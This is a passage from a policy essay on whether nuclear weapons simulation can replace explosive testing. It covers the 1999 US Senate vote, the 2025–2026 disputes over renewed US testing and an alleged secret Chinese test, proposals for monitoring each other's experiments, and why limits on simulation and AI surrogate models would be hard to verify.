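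That explanation does not involve simulation. Russia was using the treaty to make a point about parity during a wider confrontation over Ukraine. Washington could in principle address the complaint by ratifying, but it is uncertain whether Moscow would then restore its own ratification.

President Putin touched on whether laboratory work can replace testing at the Valdai forum in October 2023, a month before Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty. He said that experts usually want to test a new weapon to be sure its warhead will work, and that he was not ready to say whether Russia needed to. This was close to the reasoning of the test ban's original supporters. But the remark also suited a president who was threatening to match any American test, and Russia has published nothing that would let outsiders judge how much doubt its designers have.

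## If simulation is enough, why do some officials want to test again?

Putin said that experts usually want to test a new warhead, but he did not say whether his own experts had asked to. Two years later President Trump said outright that the United States had to test. If the scientists who run the simulations had prompted such statements, that would be strong evidence that they do not trust the results. But a government may also want to test to match or frighten a rival, and recent calls for testing have relied mostly on reasons like these.

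### What the Senate doubted in 1999

The Senate's rejection of the treaty is the clearest case of politicians turning down the ban partly because they distrusted simulation. Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997, but Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, declined to hold hearings for two years. Republican leaders then offered a vote at about two weeks' notice. When supporters saw they would lose, 62 senators signed a letter asking for a delay, but a few opponents refused. On 13 October 1999 the treaty got 48 of the 67 votes it needed, only four of them from Republicans.

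Stockpile stewardship was still young, and several of its main machines, including the laser complex at Livermore, were not yet working. The laboratory directors told a Senate committee that month that the programme had a good chance of succeeding but that they could not guarantee it. Six former defence secretaries, including James Schlesinger, Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, wrote to the Senate's leaders that they expected stewardship to need at least ten more years to mature. They also argued that nobody could know whether to trust the new methods without nuclear tests to calibrate them.

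The second objection is about validation, so neither faster computers nor AI models trained on simulations answer it.

Around 2008, the Congressional Research Service summarised the two sides for senators who might have had to vote again on the test ban treaty. Supporters pointed to twelve annual assessments that the existing weapons were safe and reliable. Opponents replied that repairs were slowly changing those warheads, and that new threats would require new weapons, which would need testing.

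The secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year since 1996 that there is no need to resume explosive tests, according to *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026), a brief for the Deep Cuts Commission, a research project on arms control. These assessments are not independent, because the people who make them also run the programme. Still, a laboratory director who had lost confidence could have formally reported it in any of those years. The assessments are therefore reasonable evidence that the laboratories trust simulation for the weapons they already have. They have no bearing on the opponents' other point, that new weapons would need tests.

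Issues besides stewardship also affected the 1999 vote. Many senators doubted that monitors could catch cheating, and relations between Clinton and the Republicans were bitter only months after his impeachment trial.

### "On an equal basis"

On 29 October 2025 Trump wrote on social media that he had instructed the Department of War, his administration's name for the Pentagon, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and that the process would begin immediately. The choice of department puzzled Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein, who host an arms control podcast. In the summary of their episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025), they pointed out that the Pentagon does not test nuclear weapons, while the Department of Energy tests them all the time without a nuclear explosion.

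Putin had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, so Trump may have meant tests of delivery systems. He could also have meant full underground explosions, very small ones, or more of the experiments the treaty allows. Lewis and Stein thought later remarks by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not clarify what he meant. Within days, however, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, ruled out explosions.

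Trump then made the comparison with rivals more explicit in a television interview published by CBS News, saying of Russia and China, "They test and we don't test. We have to test." He added that they tested so far underground that other people felt only "a little bit of a vibration". He did not suggest in that passage that American warheads might fail or that American computers were inadequate.

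Rusten does not think Wright's assurance settles the matter, and there are grounds for that view. That autumn, the United States voted for the first time against the UN General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the test ban. The resolution passed 168 to 1. Kimball (2026), in *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right*, reports an internal NNSA planning document from February 2026 that tasks the agency with carrying out the president's directive on testing before the end of 2028. The wording he quotes does not specify what kind of test. He also writes that NNSA and Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, have reaffirmed that there is no technical or military basis for explosive tests.

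In remarks published by the Arms Control Association, Kimball said that as of September 2026 the administration had taken no active steps that year towards a test explosion, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. The budget request for 2027 also has no line for such tests. If the government had lost faith in its simulations, it would presumably have started spending money on testing. It could be preparing in secret, but digging and equipping an underground test site is hard to hide from Congress and even harder to hide from satellites.

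### The accusation against China

The claim that others were already testing became more specific on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno accused China at the Conference on Disarmament of carrying out a secret explosion in June 2020. He said that China had also prepared for tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons", and that its military had muffled the signals to hide what it was doing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* describes this as the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns".

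Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary under DiNanno, described the evidence. A seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which he placed at the Lop Nur test site about 450 miles (720 kilometres) away (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Yeaw called it "a probable explosion". He said it resembled past explosions more than earthquakes and did not look like mining, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday. American officials have since put the yield at ten tonnes of TNT.

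The CTBTO, which runs the station in Kazakhstan, did not support the conclusion. Its head, Robert Floyd, first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question. After Yeaw spoke, Floyd added that it had picked up two very small events twelve seconds apart. Rusten places them more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the old test site. They were far below the network's threshold of 500 tonnes, and Floyd said it was impossible to assess their cause with confidence from those data alone.

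Ten tonnes is a fiftieth of that threshold, so the monitors could hardly have confirmed the accusation, and they could not clear China either. An on-site inspection might have settled the matter, but the treaty does not yet allow one.

China rejected the charge. Its ambassador, Shen Jian, called it "merely a pretext for resuming its own nuclear testing", as quoted in the Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Yeaw complained that China had refused to let others place seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its site in Nevada. Such a refusal is suspicious, but nuclear powers guard their test sites for many reasons, and China has resisted intrusive inspection since the 1996 negotiations.

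American officials have drawn a broader conclusion from the episode. To advertise a presentation by Yeaw at the United Nations on 8 October 2026, the US mission called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Several diplomats found the presentation confrontational, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Yeaw repeated the charge against China and reaffirmed a disputed 2019 American assessment that Russia had tested in secret. He argued that those tests could help Russia improve its shorter-range weapons.

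If Yeaw is right, Russian and Chinese designers learn things from tiny explosions that they cannot learn from computers. The American laboratories say they need no explosions at all, but they are talking about warheads that already exist, and they have a longer test record to draw on. Both claims can be true only if simulation is a poorer substitute for testing when a state wants a new warhead.

### Doubt, parity and show

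Advocates of testing give several reasons, and better simulation would answer only some of them. Mark Schneider doubts that stewardship can replace tests, but he also argues that Russia and China are testing and the United States should not hold back alone. The Heritage Foundation has urged the government to be ready to test at much shorter notice. Its analyst Robert Peters, who made the case in January 2025, was concerned mainly with deterrence and showing resolve to Russia and China as their arsenals grow.

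Other people have wanted a test, or the threat of one, for bargaining. Rusten, citing press reports from the time, writes that officials in the first Trump administration debated a test explosion in 2020 to gain leverage over Russia and China in arms control talks. After the invasion of Ukraine, some Russian commentators called for a test to show that Russia's weapons were reliable and to warn the West. Others wanted one as part of a campaign to make Western governments stop arming Ukraine.

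| Reason for testing | Who has given it | Could better simulation answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Old warheads have changed since their tests | Treaty opponents in the Senate debates; Schneider | Largely, where laboratories can measure the changes |
| A new design needs proof | Treaty opponents; Putin, tentatively | Only for designs close to tested ones |
| Rivals are testing | Trump; Schneider | No |
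| A test would show resolve | Heritage Foundation; some Russian commentators | No |
| The threat gives leverage in talks | Officials in the first Trump administration | No |

The argument about rivals has a technical version, made by the former Sandia director C. Paul Robinson, and a political version, made by Trump, in which America must test because others do. Better simulation would weaken Robinson's version, but even a perfect simulation would not weaken Trump's.

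The events of 2025 and 2026 are poor evidence that governments distrust their simulations, because the demand to test came from the president, while the agencies responsible for the weapons said testing was unnecessary. Schneider suspects the laboratories of protecting the stewardship program, but a return to testing would also bring them a lot of money and some of their old prestige, so it is unclear which outcome would benefit them more.

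Opponents of testing also rely on trust in simulation, though less completely than they sometimes suggest. In September 2026, Kimball said that further tests by any major nuclear-armed state would be technically and militarily unnecessary. In his May essay, he warned that a new round of tests would improve the weapons of America's adversaries. If tests were unnecessary for every purpose, they could not improve anyone's weapons much. His argument is sound if he means that tests are unnecessary for maintaining existing warheads but could improve new ones, as he probably does.

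The specialists Losey (2025) interviewed for *Experts*, a Defense News report, also agreed that other countries would follow an American test and get a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. Some countries would have much more to gain than others. If the United States and China each carried out ten new tests, China's total would rise by 22 per cent, from 45 to 55, and the American total by 1 per cent, from 1,030 to 1,040. China's new tests would also use modern instruments, which most of its old ones lacked.

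Rusten thinks Russia, like the United States, would lose from a general return to testing, and describes its computing and other methods as "similarly strong." Other opponents of testing rate Russian simulation lower. Like Kulacki, Rusten thinks China would gain most, but considers it extremely unlikely to break its moratorium first.

The argument that American testing would help China catch up depends on Chinese designers needing explosions to learn. If AI and laboratory experiments ever gave them as much confidence as explosions would, an American test would give them no new opportunity, and American advocates of testing could say that restraint no longer benefited the United States. For now, both supporters and opponents of testing in Washington assume that designers can still learn from explosions, whatever they say about American laboratories.

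Testing would do harm however good any country's simulations are. Rusten expects that if one nuclear power tests, others will follow, with North Korea among the most likely, and thinks this could help unravel the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kimball writes that even if China did explode a device at Lop Nur in 2020, a second wrong would not correct the first.

### Watching each other's experiments

The dispute over 2020 is about an experiment that outsiders could not see. The United States, Russia and China still do weapons work at their old test sites, and from a distance a subcritical experiment and a very small nuclear explosion may look alike. In 2005 a group of independent experts, including members of the Arms Control Association, proposed that the nuclear powers adopt confidence-building measures at these sites. Kimball recalled in October 2026, in remarks for the Arms Control Association,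 that some governments thought the idea premature.

In June 2023 Jill Hruby, who then ran America's NNSA, said her agency was open to a system of "reciprocal observation with radiation detection equipment at each other's subcritical experiments", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Defending the De Facto Nuclear Test Ban*. Such a check is possible because the treaty bans self-sustaining chain reactions, which release many more neutrons than experiments that stop short of one. Observers with suitable detectors nearby could confirm which had happened without being told what the experiment was for. Rusten adds that NNSA has had its laboratories study methods it might use at its underground laboratory in Nevada.

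Weapons scientists would worry that a foreign instrument might reveal more than a yes-or-no answer, so both sides would have to agree on equipment that each could inspect and trust. Observers would also see only the experiments they were invited to, so a state could cheat elsewhere or on another day. Observation would therefore be better at clearing honest states of suspicion than at catching dishonest ones, unless governments combined it with better remote detection.

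On 30 September 2026, NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions, especially muffled ones. NNSA (2026) described a muffled explosion as the type of test that the United States had determined China carried out in June 2020. Scientists will use the measurements to check their models and refine the software that interprets signals. People who look for tests need real measurements to validate their models, as warhead designers do, but unlike the designers they may legally set off an explosion close to the kind they want to study.

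The experiment may help to identify a future test, but it cannot show what happened in 2020. It also improves an American capability rather than an international one, so other governments would have to take Washington's word for the results. It may add to suspicion, because Russia and others have questioned American activity in Nevada after similar chemical explosions there in 2023 and 2024.

On 1 May 2026 France, Britain and the United States proposed that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states discuss ways to build confidence in test monitoring, including detection "of tests of any yield". Officials from the five states met in New York in the week of 5 October, but none of their governments has described the results.

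In the same week, CNN reported that Chinese and American officials had discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites. A CNN source cited in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) said that China first raised the idea, which concerned the American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, a syndicated version of the original report by Atwood and Winkie (2026), describes the Trump administration as pushing for the visits. Both could be true if China raised the idea and Washington then wanted to extend it to test sites. 观察者网's Chinese account of the report, *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), describes the contacts as informal and preliminary, and adds that test sites were also discussed and that Reuters could not verify the story.

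Senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association on 9 October that they had not proposed reciprocal visits. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that Beijing was not discussing such exchanges with Washington, according to a Russian state news site (Feshchuk, 2026, *Эксперт оценил планы США и Китая по взаимным визитам на ядерные объекты*). Governments often deny talks at this stage, so CNN may still be right, but the denials suggest that any agreement is a long way off.

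A visit to a test site with the right instruments could help settle whether experiments there are subcritical. A visit to a weapons laboratory would show almost nothing about what either side had exploded, but it would let scientists get to know one another and perhaps explain their programmes, as scientists from American and Chinese laboratories did in the 1990s before accusations of espionage ended the contacts.

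On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement included no steps to limit arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But Xi left out China's usual condition that Washington and Moscow must make deep cuts before China joins any arms control. China may be softening its position, or Xi may have omitted the condition only because his speech was short.

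At the start of December 2026, no nuclear-weapon state had openly tested. The United States had neither withdrawn nor proved its accusation. The president's instruction was still in force, but there was no agreement on what it meant.

### Why nobody could check a limit on simulation

All these proposals concern explosions, and none would restrict what a laboratory learns from an experiment that observers have confirmed to be subcritical, or what it calculates afterwards. The methods for checking explosions would not help a government that accepted India's old complaint and wanted to limit simulation itself.

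Distant instruments can detect the energy a nuclear explosion sends through rock and the radioactive gas it sometimes releases. A simulation has hardly any outward effect except the computer's electricity use, which looks the same whether the computer is modeling a warhead or the climate.

Inspectors would therefore have to read the laboratory's secret software and its input data, which no nuclear power would show to a rival. Showing them to inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons would spread knowledge that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to contain.

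Engineers run many of the same calculations to check whether an ageing warhead still works as they do to adapt it for a new role. Even inspectors with full access would have to judge what the engineers intended to do with the results in order to enforce a ban on adapting warheads. A ban on chain reactions is easier to apply because it depends only on whether the reaction sustains itself.

Governments might try to limit computing power instead, since large computers are at least visible. Surrogate models would weaken such a limit. Suppose a treaty allowed each weapons laboratory 10,000 hours a year on a large computer, and one full simulation took ten hours. The laboratory could run 1,000 simulations, enough to compare 1,000 variants of a design. If it used those runs to train a surrogate, it could then compare a million variants on ordinary machines that the limit did not cover.

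The limit would still have some effect, because 1,000 runs fall far short of the tens of thousands of examples that Ahrens and colleagues thought a complex problem would need. But a trained model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes and keep anywhere, so a later agreement to destroy such models would be almost useless.

Checking a promise not to use simulation for new warheads, like the one Pakistan suggested in 1996, would be slow and uncertain, because outsiders usually see the missile and not the nuclear device inside it. A treaty containing such a promise would also need the approval of the U.S. Senate, which in 1999 doubted whether monitors could detect small explosions. Yeaw calls the existing ban unverifiable even though more than 300 monitoring facilities support it, and a limit on simulation would have no such facilities.
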